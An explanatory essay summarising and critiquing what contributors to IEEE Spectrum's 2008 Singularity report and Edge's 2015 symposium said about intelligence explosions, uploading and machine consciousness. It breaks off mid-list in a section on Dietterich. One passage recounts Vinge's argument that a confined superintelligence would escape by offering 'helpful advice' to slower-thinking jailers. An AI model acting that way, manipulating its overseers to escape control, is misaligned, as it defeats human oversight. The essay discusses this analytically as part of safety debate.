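# What scientists said about the Singularity and thinking machines in IEEE Spectrum (2008) and Edge (2015)

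## What were the two symposia, and what were they about?

The Singularity is a predicted period of very rapid change that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), published a special report on it. In January 2015 Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas, published 186 short essays on a related question, "What do you think about machines that think?" Both were written symposia, in which an editor asks many people to write on one subject. Together they give the opinions of about two hundred scientists, engineers, philosophers, artists and writers on whether machines will outthink people and what would happen then.

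### The two publications

The core of Spectrum's report was a set of feature essays, most of them by invited specialists. The editor Glenn Zorpette introduced them in *Waiting for the Rapture*. The science writer John Horgan wrote on consciousness, as did the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi. Rodney Brooks of MIT wrote on robotics, Robin Hanson on economics, Richard Jones on nanotechnology, Alfred Nordmann on philosophy and Bill Arnold on semiconductors. Sally Adee, an intern at the magazine, reported on an attempt to map the brain. Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer whose 1993 essay had started the modern discussion, wrote the closing piece. These were full-length articles. Horgan's *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), for example, fills six pages.

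A two-page chart by Paul Wallich, *Who's Who in the Singularity* (2008), came straight after it. Spectrum's advance notice, which Nanowerk published on 16 May as *The singularity* (2008), described the chart as a scorecard of believers and unbelievers. The magazine also asked ten "tech luminaries" whether the Singularity would happen, and they gave short answers. *The Singularity* (2008), a post on the Science Fiction Biology blog, lists all ten, including Gordon Moore of Intel, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Spectrum planned to add videos and an interactive model of a human body with high-tech parts to its website later.

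Edge worked on another scale and with a single form. John Brockman, the literary agent who publishes and edits the site, puts one question a year to a large group of thinkers and then turns the answers into a book. In 2006 he asked "What is your dangerous idea?" and in 2009 "What will change everything?" For 2015, Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) gives a total of 131,500 words, which comes to about 700 words a response. That is room for one idea and perhaps an example. A few responses have two or three authors, so slightly more than 186 people took part. Newspapers in Germany, Spain and Argentina printed selections within the month. The book was out by 20 November 2015, the date on Bensinger's *What to think about machines that think* (2015), and it ran to 541 pages, according to MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence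 Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make very capable AI safe.)

At least three people appear in both collections: Brooks, Pinker and the technology commentator Esther Dyson.

Both publications are canvasses, which are collections of views from people an editor chose to ask, with no defined population or sampling rule. A survey, by contrast, puts the same questions to a sample drawn from a defined population, with a known response rate. If several distinguished scientists in a canvass hold a view, we can't conclude that most scientists do. Magazines like canvasses because they are quick and bring in good writers. Spectrum ran another in June 2017, *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*.

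### Good's argument

The idea behind both collections comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good wrote in a note to the paper that it grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, the later one at an IEEE meeting.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

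The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out that last step in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts from a machine, M1, that people have designed and that is better than people at designing machines. M1 can therefore design a machine, M2, that is more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed M1, M2 must be more intelligent than M1. The same reasoning applies to M2, and the series continues if every machine does what it is capable of. Writers now usually call this process recursive self-improvement, because each system helps to build a more capable successor.

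Chalmers also set the whole case out as three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person (before long).
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person (soon after).
3. If there is that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse (soon after).

The last of these is superintelligence. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He also attached a condition to each premise, that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop them.

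The argument works only if intelligence can be compared between systems, which Chalmers granted for the sake of discussion while noting that others might not. It also doesn't specify how large each improvement is, and the total gain can be limited even if every machine is more intelligent than the last. If the first redesign adds ten points on some scale of intelligence, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, the total gain never exceeds twenty points. Whether intelligence explodes or levels off in Good's series depends on whether the gains shrink and how fast, which no definition of "ultraintelligent" can settle.

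Chalmers distinguished Good's argument from one about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had set out in 1985. If computer speed doubles every two years with designers working at human speed, and human-level machines then take over the designing, their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit inside four years. Chalmers pointed out that the laws of physics rule this out, though he thought the limits probably lie far above the human brain. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, since machines might get faster without having better ideas, or become cleverer in slow stages. Enthusiasts who talk of new generations arriving in weeks or days are usually relying on both.

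### Vinge's window and Kurzweil's merger

The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in the 1950s for the point to which accelerating technology seemed to be heading, though Good did not use it for what he described. Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, took up the word in an opinion article in 1983. It caught on after he wrote a paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In it, Vinge (1993) treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He argued that once minds greater than ours drive events, our models of the future stop working, and that the nearest comparison is the rise of humankind among the animals.

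Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might achieve it on their own, or large networks might achieve it together with their users. People might become so closely coupled to computers that the pair counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades, so Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising things within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated those dates in his talk notes *The Technological Singularity* (2010).

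Vinge's forecast was unusually candid because he also described what would happen if it were wrong. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw processing power. A minority suspected that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believe, in which case the computers of the time might have fallen short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to sustain it. The result would be very powerful computers without a runaway increase in intelligence.

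The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wider public in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In Good's version, machines leave people behind, but Kurzweil, in an interview with the site tompeters.com, described the Singularity as an amplification of our own intelligence through a merger with the nonbiological intelligence we are creating. The first step is to recreate both the hardware and the software of human intelligence in a machine. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, an estimate that Chalmers traced to the prospect of whole-brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* puts Kurzweil's date for the Singularity itself at around 2045.

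Uploading builds on emulation. If engineers can simulate a brain, they might simulate a particular person's brain, and that person might then outlive their body. Zorpette called this the "life-everlasting" version of the Singularity and named Kurzweil as its leading spokesman, but acknowledged that other versions don't include uploading.

One of these versions can fail while the others hold. Good's argument would be unaffected if uploading proved impossible, if a perfect simulation of someone turned out to be only a copy and the person did not survive, or if Kurzweil's dates slipped by a century. People might also merge with their machines gradually, without an intelligence explosion. So when a contributor to either collection dismisses or embraces "the Singularity", it helps to check which version they had in mind.

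### Whether people can choose the goals

In his most famous sentence, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. Vinge quoted the proviso in 1993, but Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. The omission is understandable, since the argument for an intelligence explosion is about how capable the machines become, not what they would use the capability for.

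Vinge thought that Good had not followed the worry through. He considered two safeguards that the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had proposed, confining the machine and building rules into it. He argued against confinement by comparing the machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about 2,700 years to plan in each of the jailers' days, and would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally made escape possible. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous models.

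The jail case is the stronger of the two replies. It has some force for any machine that must give advice to be useful, although it assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. The point about rules is weaker than it looks. Vinge showed only that builders who left rules out would win, not that rules must fail, and his conclusion holds only if safety puts builders at a serious disadvantage and nobody can hold the competitors to a common standard.

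Later writers focused on designing an AI's goals rather than restraining it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, gave the name *Friendly AI* to a highly capable AI whose goals are specified so that its actions are good for people. In his Edge essay, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the term *value alignment* for making a machine's goals match what people want. In either case, there would be no need to confine the machine, because it would have no goal that conflicts with ours. But somebody would have to state what people want precisely enough for a machine to act on it. This is even harder if recursive self-improvement is possible, because people write only the first machine's goals, and those goals must survive every later redesign.

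### From 2008 to 2015

When Spectrum's issue came out, the Singularity interested mostly enthusiasts, and a film of Kurzweil's book was due that summer. Chalmers, writing two years later, regretted that academics had largely ignored the idea, and said it was discussed in internet forums, popular books and workshops at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). The machines of the time gave little cause for alarm. In *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, Koch and Tononi (2008) wrote that computer vision programs could read ZIP codes on envelopes and pick out pedestrians in street scenes, but failed completely at anything much less constrained. In those circumstances, the promise of immortality was what most provoked Zorpette, an engineering editor. He opened with humanity's old wish to escape death, repeated the joke that the Singularity is "the rapture of the geeks", and left the danger from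 machines to science-fiction writers.

The first change over the next seven years was the progress of deep learning, a method in which a network of many layers of simple units adjusts itself to a large set of examples. The underlying idea was old. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in one of the Edge essays that MIRI excerpted, recalls that the first such networks, in the 1980s, had trouble telling a handwritten 7 from a 5, and that researchers said they needed far larger computers and millions of examples instead of thousands. They eventually got both, along with some new technical ideas. By 2014 a program could label a photograph, in English, as a baby with a stuffed toy. Brooks, who gives that example in his own essay, says specialists would not have predicted such performance five years earlier.

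The subject became famous in 2014. That year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines far more intelligent than people might come about and why controlling them could be hard. In early December the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and newspapers around the world reported his warning.

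Brockman posted his question about a month later. He cited Bostrom and Hawking in the first paragraph of his prompt, before the question, and told contributors that they had had enough of science fiction and the movies. The prompt does not mention mind uploading, which had dominated Spectrum's introduction.

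## What did IEEE Spectrum's contributors say about the Singularity in 2008?

Two people who read Spectrum's report in June 2008 formed opposite impressions of it. In *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, jbcarr83 (2008) told readers of the technology site Slashdot that the report included both sides but that most of the articles expected a Singularity. *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008), a blog post, found a great deal of scepticism, most of it about immortality, mind uploading and runaway AI. Both impressions had some basis. Koch, Tononi and Brooks, for instance, all expected people to build conscious machines eventually but doubted that it would happen as soon as the enthusiasts thought.

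Much of the argument was about consciousness. Zorpette wrote in his introduction that the idea of a conscious machine is central to every version of the Singularity. Horgan wrote about consciousness, as did Koch and Tononi, who also contributed a sidebar each. Good's argument doesn't need consciousness, since a machine that designs better machines would start a series of improvements whether or not it felt anything. Consciousness matters far more to uploading, because few people would want to be replaced by a program with no inner life. In its announcement of the issue, which Nanowerk carried as *The Singularity*, the magazine complained that the debate was too fixated on avoiding death. But the issue gave much more space to whether a mind could move into a computer than to whether machines could improve themselves.

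### The neural code

Horgan argued that nobody can move a mind into a computer without knowing how a brain produces one. According to *The Singularity*, Andy Ross's condensed version of most of the report on his website, Horgan first accepted the enthusiasts' case on hardware. If a brain has a quadrillion synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) and each handles about ten signals a second, the brain performs ten quadrillion operations a second. Supercomputers were on course to pass that figure within a decade. But a computer also needs software, and to copy the brain's software researchers would have to work out the neural code, the rules by which pulses in nerve cells represent perceptions, memories and decisions.

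The neuroscientists in Horgan's essay disagreed even about what kind of neural code to look for. A cell might carry information only in how often it fires, or also in the exact timing of its pulses. William Bialek of Princeton calculated that using timing as well would bring the brain close to the theoretical limit on how much information it could carry. Gerald Edelman thought large groups of neurons compete until one group best matches what the eyes or ears are taking in. Wolf Singer favoured a code based on groups of neurons firing in step, but suspected the brain uses several codes at once. Koch thought there might be no universal principle.

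No one had a good way to read the code from a living brain, either. Theodore Berger's group in Los Angeles had built chips that mimic the firing of the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, and Berger suggested that brain chips might one day let people load expertise instantly. Andrew Schwartz, whose monkeys controlled robotic arms through implants, replied that no one has any idea how the brain encodes memories. The best instrument available was an electrode that a surgeon pushes through a hole in the skull. Enthusiasts accepted that electrodes would not be enough and predicted that nanobots, robots small enough to enter the brain, would record every neuron.

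Richard Jones's essay *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture* criticized the kind of nanomachine that Eric Drexler had proposed, and jbcarr83 judged his objections very sound. If nanobots are impossible, that is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to be uploaded while alive, but it would not prevent a computer program from designing a better program.

Horgan's argument has the same limit. It works well against anyone who puts a date on uploading, because we can't say how long it will take to copy something when we don't know what to copy, but it is much weaker against claims about machines built on other principles. IBM's engineers didn't need to know how a grandmaster's neurons represent a position to build Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Not knowing the neural code also gives us no reason to think the work will take a century rather than thirty years.

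Horgan also cites the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who suspected that the brain computes above and below the level of neurons and synapses, through genetic, hormonal and other processes, so its total power may be many orders of magnitude greater than enthusiasts assume. That would undermine the estimate of ten quadrillion operations a second, and any forecast that bases its date on when computers will match the brain. A minority at Vinge's 1992 workshop had a similar worry.

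### Koch and Tononi's test

Koch and Tononi were more hopeful about machine consciousness than Horgan. They believed that consciousness is part of the natural world and depends only on mathematics, logic and the laws of physics, chemistry and biology, so they saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have it.

Koch and Tononi began by listing what a conscious machine could do without. Dreamers are conscious, although they are almost cut off from their surroundings and largely paralysed. H.M., a patient who lost most of his hippocampus to surgery in 1953, could form no new long-term memories but was plainly conscious. Other patients who had lost language, or who felt no emotion after damage to the front of the brain, still had experiences. Koch and Tononi assumed that a machine needs nothing for consciousness that a natural organism can do without, so they ruled out memory, language,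 emotion, self-reflection, attention and contact with the world as requirements.

In their view, that leaves integrated information. A photodiode that beeps when a screen lights up distinguishes two states, light and dark. A person who sees the same screen go dark also rules out red, blue, the Statue of Liberty and everything else that might have appeared, and so gains far more information. But a large amount of information isn't enough for consciousness. A one-megapixel camera whose pixels are on or off can record 2 to the power of 1,000,000 different patterns, and it isn't conscious either. Its million photodiodes work independently, so cutting the connections between them would change nothing, whereas cutting the connections in a brain would be disastrous. The theory's measure of integrated information, Φ (the Greek letter phi), is the amount of information, in bits, that a system generates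 as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. In a sidebar, Tononi gave a single photodiode a Φ of 1 bit and the camera's chip a Φ of 0.

Koch and Tononi proposed testing whether a machine is conscious by showing it a picture and asking what is going on. Their example was a frame from the film *Repo Man*. A person might say that it shows a robbery, with one man pointing a gun at another, perhaps a shop assistant. If asked for more, the person could add that the bottles suggest a liquor store and the English-language newspaper suggests the United States. To pass, a machine must give the gist, say which objects are in the picture and which are missing (there is no getaway car), and explain how things are related, for instance that the second man has his hands up because the first is pointing a gun at him. A human judge must be unable to tell its descriptions from a person's, and the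 machine must do as well with every other scene.

Koch and Tononi expected programs to be able to label thousands of common objects "very soon", but said that these programs would still be far from conscious. They added that a program with a rule for spotting robberies might raise a false alarm when a five-year-old walked in with a toy pistol.

This is a clear and demanding test of whether a machine understands pictures, but a less convincing test of consciousness. Koch and Tononi had just rejected conversation and chess as tests because programs had done well at both with no evidence of consciousness, and describing a picture is the same general kind of performance. On their own theory, a system is conscious because of how its parts are connected, which its answers don't reveal. In his sidebar, Tononi called the cerebellum, at the base of the brain, a powerful computer that contributes little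 or nothing to consciousness because it is too modular. A machine built like that might describe pictures very well and experience nothing. Koch and Tononi were in effect betting that no such machine could cope with every possible scene. Measuring Φ directly would settle the question, but Tononi wrote that researchers can do that only for very simple systems.

Koch and Tononi believed in conscious machines but had little faith in the method that uploaders rely on. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and scientists finished mapping its roughly 6,000 chemical synapses in 1986, but more than twenty years later there was no working model of its nervous system. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons and a couple of hundred trillion synapses (a rough figure, lower than Horgan's), and the strengths of those synapses keep changing. Koch and Tononi thought it more plausible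 to start with a simplified, mammal-like design and evolve it. They mentioned vision systems from Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, which learned to categorise images through layers of neuron-like elements and did about as well as the best programs of the day. Those systems were still brittle, and performed worse when researchers moved the test from cloudy New England to sunny California.

### Hanson's third Singularity

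Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, relied on the method that Koch and Tononi distrusted. His essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, is the most detailed positive case in the issue. Hanson defined a singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, followed by rapid and uneven change. He counted two in human history, the arrival of farming and the Industrial Revolution. In his account, growth was steady within each era and jumped from one era to the next.

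| Era | Time for the economy or population to double | Doublings | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 | |
| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 | about 60 times |

If there is another jump and it resembles the last two, growth will speed up by 60 to 250 times. Hanson concluded that the world economy would then double in a week to a month. But dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by his own figures gives a range of about three weeks to three months, which is a good deal slower than he wrote, though still astonishing.

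His dates are less precise still. If each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next jump was already overdue in 2008. Hanson also included a more speculative era in which animal brains grew, which he credited with 16 doublings, and got a date of around 2075. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take about ninety years, so his figures again imply a later date, near 2100. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* summarises a 1998 paper in which he approached the question through the supply of investment capital and put the change about a century and a half away. Economic history evidently doesn't settle the date, and Hanson himself called the pattern speculative, but he thought it foolish to ignore it.

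In the stronger part of his essay, Hanson asked what could cause such a jump. Improving one part of a large system usually improves the whole only slightly. For example, computers had doubled in power for their price every couple of years, but people using word processors barely noticed. Hanson therefore ruled out any invention that affects only one sector. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly lower the cost of capital in manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of the US economy. But human labour goes into everything, and wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for labour could change the growth rate of the whole economy.

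Hanson looked to whole-brain emulation as a substitute. Engineers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to locate every part of every neuron, add models of how each type of part turns inputs into outputs, and run the result on a computer. He thought this gave the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century, because nobody would have to understand the mind first. The first machine might cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less.

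He then explained why copies of human workers would do what centuries of machinery had not. He imagined a landscape where the sea covers the tasks that machines do best and people do the tasks on the high ground. As machines improve, the water rises, flooding some tasks and making the rest more valuable, just as the mass-produced car lowered stable hands' pay but raised designers' pay. But if a wide plateau lies just above the waterline, a small rise floods a huge number of tasks at once. Emulations would create such a plateau because they would be about as good as people at most things. Growth would then accelerate because building a worker takes far less time than raising one. Workers would also get cheaper as fast as computers do, and a faster-growing economy would spend more on improving computers.

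Hanson thought people who owned land or businesses would become rich very quickly, and that a small part of that wealth would keep everyone comfortable. But if machines took over every task, most people could not live on their wages, and the machines would earn barely enough to pay for a tiny body and some electricity. Employers would copy whichever minds worked best, and if those were docile, there might be trillions of copies of a very few docile people.

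A lot depends on the neuron models, which Hanson admitted might take longer than the scanners or the hardware. But he saw no reason to expect the remaining types of neuron to be harder to model than those researchers had already done. He mentioned Project Blue Brain, which had modelled about 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses from a rat, and a Stockholm team that had simulated 8 million neurons. The roundworm is a problem for him, because scientists had the complete wiring diagram of its tiny brain and still couldn't make it run. Simulations of millions of neurons show that computers can handle that many, but not that the models behave like any particular animal. In another article in the issue, Sally Adee reported on work to map the fruit fly's brain at the Janelia Farm research centre. The centre's director, Gerry Rubin, called that a twenty-year problem and reckoned that solving it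 would be a fifth of the way to understanding the human mind.

Hanson's rule about parts and wholes may also weaken his own argument. If mental work became almost free, energy, raw materials and construction would be the parts that limit the whole economy, and it isn't obvious that builders could double the world's factories in three weeks, or even three months.

Still, Hanson says his forecast doesn't need machines that become ever more intelligent. He briefly describes the intelligence explosion and the idea that Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts, might one day know enough to read and teach itself. He calls such scenarios "interesting but unlikely to come to pass anytime soon". His Singularity doesn't involve the recursive self-improvement that Good described, so anyone who cites him in support of Good has misread him.

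### Nordmann on growth curves

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that arguments from growth were worthless. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) first denied that technology had accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, plastics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the growth of information technology. Productivity did rise sharply after about 1750, but he attributed this to capitalism, with its new markets and ever finer division of labour, and said that economic growth isn't the same as technological progress.

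Hanson partly agreed. World output grew fairly steadily between 1950 and 2003, and he found little in the figures to suggest that innovation had been speeding up. Nordmann thought this lack of acceleration removed the reason to expect a Singularity, but Hanson's model has steady growth before every jump, so the same evidence is consistent with it. That also means we can't tell from steady growth whether a jump is coming.

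Nordmann's second complaint was that enthusiasts extrapolated too far from Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months. He thought the law had held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums keeping to it, and engineers in the industry expected it to run into physical limits. Enthusiasts extended it indefinitely and also applied it to biology and the study of the mind, where nobody was working to such a plan.

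Nordmann gave the example of brain-machine interfaces, through which people could send a computer 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40, or about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that this would be as fast as speech by 2020. If the rate rises by the same amount each year, it reaches about 173 bits a minute in 2020, or some twenty letters, which is far slower than speech. If it rises by the same factor each year, it reaches about 1.4 million bits a minute, hundreds of times faster than anyone talks. Both curves fit the two measurements, so we can't choose between them from those measurements alone. Nordmann didn't do this calculation, but objected that the curve leaves out the real obstacle, which is the intense concentration a user needs to send each bit. Removing that obstacle would require much more knowledge of how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain.

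Nordmann also asked why intelligent people believe such forecasts, and blamed the way scientists now work. In projects that combine several disciplines, an engineer has to take a physiologist's word for things, and vice versa, and researchers seeking large grants together have little reason to challenge one another's bolder claims. This may well be true, but it only explains why a false forecast might spread and doesn't show that the forecast is false.

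Nordmann's own evidence about acceleration is also thin, since it depends on which inventions he chose to list. A reader using the name TomC posted a long list of changes since 1957 under the essay. He then argued, more convincingly, that a history of accelerating technology would support the Singularity but isn't necessary for it. The Singularity depends on whether people can build an AI that improves itself, which Nordmann's arguments barely address.

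### Sudden or gradual?

Vinge (2008) had the last word in the issue with *Signs of the singularity*, and used part of it to answer the other contributors. He conceded to Nordmann that using trends for outright forecasting invites embarrassment, but thought trends could still show that a Singularity was possible. He pointed to life's long movement towards greater complexity and the improvement of computer hardware. He stood by his 1993 deadline of 2030, barring a catastrophe. He expected the Singularity to come through some combination of five routes. Four were roughly those of his 1993 paper: AI, closer links between people and computers (which he called intelligence amplification), biomedical improvement of the brain, and the internet, where humanity and its networks together might count as a superhuman being. The fifth, which was new, was what he called Digital Gaia, in which the superhuman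 being is the network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects.

Vinge thought that amplification was near, and that a trained person with a good computer could already look very smart. He thought an internet Singularity would leave the most room to argue about whether it had happened. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, because the everyday world would become noticeably strange. In the same issue, Tekla Perry profiled Kurzweil and Neil Gershenfeld of MIT. Gershenfeld was working towards something similar to Digital Gaia, in which computation becomes part of physical objects until the boundary between bits and atoms disappears.

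Vinge's forecast includes five possible routes to the Singularity, so any one objection is less likely to defeat it. When Brooks suggested that computation may be the wrong way to understand what the brain does, Vinge agreed that this could prevent the Singularity if we are badly wrong about the nature of thought, but answered that the relevant research covers much more than formal computation. Having several routes also makes the forecast harder to refute. If the connected population of the world can count as a superhuman being, people could claim in 2030 that the prediction had come true without being able to point to anything in particular.

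Vinge's account of a "hard takeoff", which Gizmodo reprinted, is the closest thing in the issue to Good's explosion. In it, researchers get one experiment right, and the result transforms the world within hours. Vinge gave two reasons for thinking this possible. The first was that malicious software can spread extremely fast, as the Slammer worm did in 2003. The second was that the last event of comparable size was the rise of humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals could.

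Neither reason shows that the transition could happen within hours. Slammer shows how fast a finished program can spread through computers that are already running, which would matter once a superhuman program existed. But its copies were no cleverer than the original, so it isn't evidence of how quickly such a program could design its successor. The rise of humans is evidence that a more intelligent species can outpace the others, but it happened over many thousands of years. To justify a timescale of hours, Vinge needs something like Solomonoff's earlier speed argument, in which faster machines shorten each round of design.

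Brooks, who built robots at MIT and had co-founded iRobot, also expected a Singularity, but a slow one. He called it "a period, not an event", a phrase already in the title of his talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, according to IEET's *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*. He argued that people are machines, made of billions of biomolecules that follow physical rules. If we learned those rules, we could in principle reproduce them in silicon and steel, and the result would have real intelligence, emotions and even consciousness. Machines would reach that point generation by generation, under the usual economic and social pressures, and probably not before 2030. Meanwhile, people would put more and more technology into their own bodies, so humans and machines would partly merge.

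Brooks gave a list of what an artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would have to be able to do:

- recognise objects as well as a 2-year-old, who can tell that something is a shoe without having seen that kind of shoe before;
- use language as well as a 4-year-old, who copes with strange accents, background noise and unfinished sentences;
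- use its hands as well as a 6-year-old, who can tie shoelaces, pick up a playing card and handle unfamiliar things in a pocket without looking;
- understand other people as well as an 8-year-old, who knows that her mother will look for the chocolate in the drawer because she didn't see it being moved.

Brooks already had at least two of these goals in 2005, when Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward* reported that he hoped to achieve the dexterity of a 6-year-old and the object recognition of a toddler. In 2008 he said the best robots could manage at most one of the manual skills, and only with some particular object. He thought a machine with all four abilities might take 10 years or 100, since it would need fundamental breakthroughs and not just faster computers.

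The list is useful because anyone can check it, and it came from somebody who had tried to build such machines. But it describes a human-like robot and leaves out designing machines, the one ability Good's argument depends on. A program that could design better chips and learning methods than any engineer might begin the series without being able to tie a shoelace. Brooks could have replied that no machine will become a good engineer without first acquiring a child's grasp of objects and people. He did say that these abilities might have been the foundation for higher intelligence in human evolution, but that doesn't show that machines must follow the same order.

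Brooks mentioned the feedback from one generation of machines to the next and called the arguments for it plausible, though not certain. But he never explained why the feedback would be weak enough to keep progress gradual. Hanson gave the best reason in the issue, which is that large systems improve through many small gains, mostly made by the people who build and use things. Brooks's phrase "a period" is also vague, since a Singularity that took five years would fit it and would satisfy most of the people he was criticising.

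### The ten short answers

Spectrum published the opinions of ten luminaries in boxes titled "Expert View". In Hofstadter's box, on the last page of Koch and Tononi's essay, the entry under "Singularity will occur" is "Someday in the distant future", and the entry under "Machine consciousness will occur" is "Yes". He expects Moore's Law to continue for "20 more years". A comment follows these entries. The boxes don't define "Singularity", and they have a heading for consciousness but none for machines that improve themselves.

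Only Jeff Hawkins defined the Singularity and then argued against it. Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, was trying to build a computer memory system modelled on the human neocortex. He defined the Singularity as intelligent machines designing other intelligent machines until intelligence grows exponentially in a short time, and said it would never happen. He argued that exponential growth consumes matter, energy and time exponentially, and that these always run out. He also argued that intelligence comes largely from experience and training rather than from the size of a brain or its algorithms. He still expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, possibly soon.

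Hawkins's point about resources is correct, since all exponential growth stops somewhere, but he gave no reason to think that intelligence would stop close to the human level. His point about training is better because it concerns the speed of each step in Good's series. If every new design has to learn about the world before it can do anything clever, a generation can't take minutes. Hanson's essay contains a partial answer, which is that somebody could train one machine intensively and then copy it, so the copies wouldn't need training. But an intelligence explosion consists of new designs, and the first machine of each new design would still have to be trained.

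Hofstadter doubted that a Singularity would come in the next couple of centuries because he thought life and intelligence were far more complex than the enthusiasts believe. If it did come, he said, people might "go the way of the dinosaurs". Gordon Bell of Microsoft, who had led or helped with the design of many early minicomputers, broadly supported the idea but had trouble seeing the particular transitions that would carry exponential growth from one stage to the next. He didn't elaborate, but his objection is specific, and enthusiasts who assume smooth growth have no answer to it.

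Steven Pinker said there was not the slightest reason to believe in a coming Singularity. He argued that being able to imagine a future doesn't make it likely, and gave as examples the domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars predicted in his childhood. He added that processing power doesn't magically solve problems, which is a fair objection to arguments based on hardware alone. But his examples are one-sided, because he listed only predictions that failed. He also didn't address the argument that a machine might design a better one.

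T.J. Rodgers, the head of Cypress Semiconductor, compared technological singularities to extraterrestrial life, saying that if they existed, we would have seen them by now. That is no argument against a future singularity on Earth. It might be somewhat persuasive if he meant that civilisations elsewhere should have gone through one and left traces, but he didn't say so.

Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named, thought a Singularity was unlikely, at least for a long time. He said he didn't know why he felt that way, but he suggested that human development involves much more than intellect, such as the use of our fingers and the rest of the body. He couldn't see machines reaching that level of complexity, even if they became intellectually more capable than people. Good's argument requires only a machine with greater intellectual ability, and Moore's reasoning allows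 for that.

The contributors who were more favourable gave little reasoning. John Casti, who built computer simulations of human systems, considered the idea scientifically and philosophically sound and thought the only real issue was how long it would take. He expected a new species to end the supremacy of *Homo sapiens*, after which humans and machines would go their separate ways. Jim Fruchterman, an engineer who ran a non-profit technology company, found the theory plausible in the sense that he expected a major shift in the rate of technological change. In Hanson's account, farmers had already been through such a shift. Fruchterman also said that futurists are much better at projecting simple measures such as Moore's Law than at predicting changes in society.

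Esther Dyson wrote only that the singularity she was interested in would come from biology rather than machines. Eric Hahn, a software investor and former chief technology officer of Netscape, called machine intelligence one of the great remaining problems of computer science but made no predictions. He thought we could do more good in the next few decades by improving the health and education of the people already here.

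## What did Edge's contributors say in 2015 about machines that improve themselves?

Spectrum's contributors had said fairly little about Good's idea, but in 2015 many of Edge's, especially the computer scientists, gave an opinion on it. Any apparent replies between their essays are coincidental. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who took part, mentions in *Edge Essay* (2015), a post on his website, that the contributors did not see the other responses before sending in their own.

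### Dietterich's four steps

The most careful account of how an intelligence explosion would work came from a computer scientist who thought people could prevent one. Thomas Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, objected to the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, as if AI researchers were handling a kind of "Smartonium" that would go off if too much of it collected in one place. Connecting AI programs together would not set off an explosion, he argued. Somebody would have to build a very particular kind of system, which could do four things:

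1. carry out experiments on the world;
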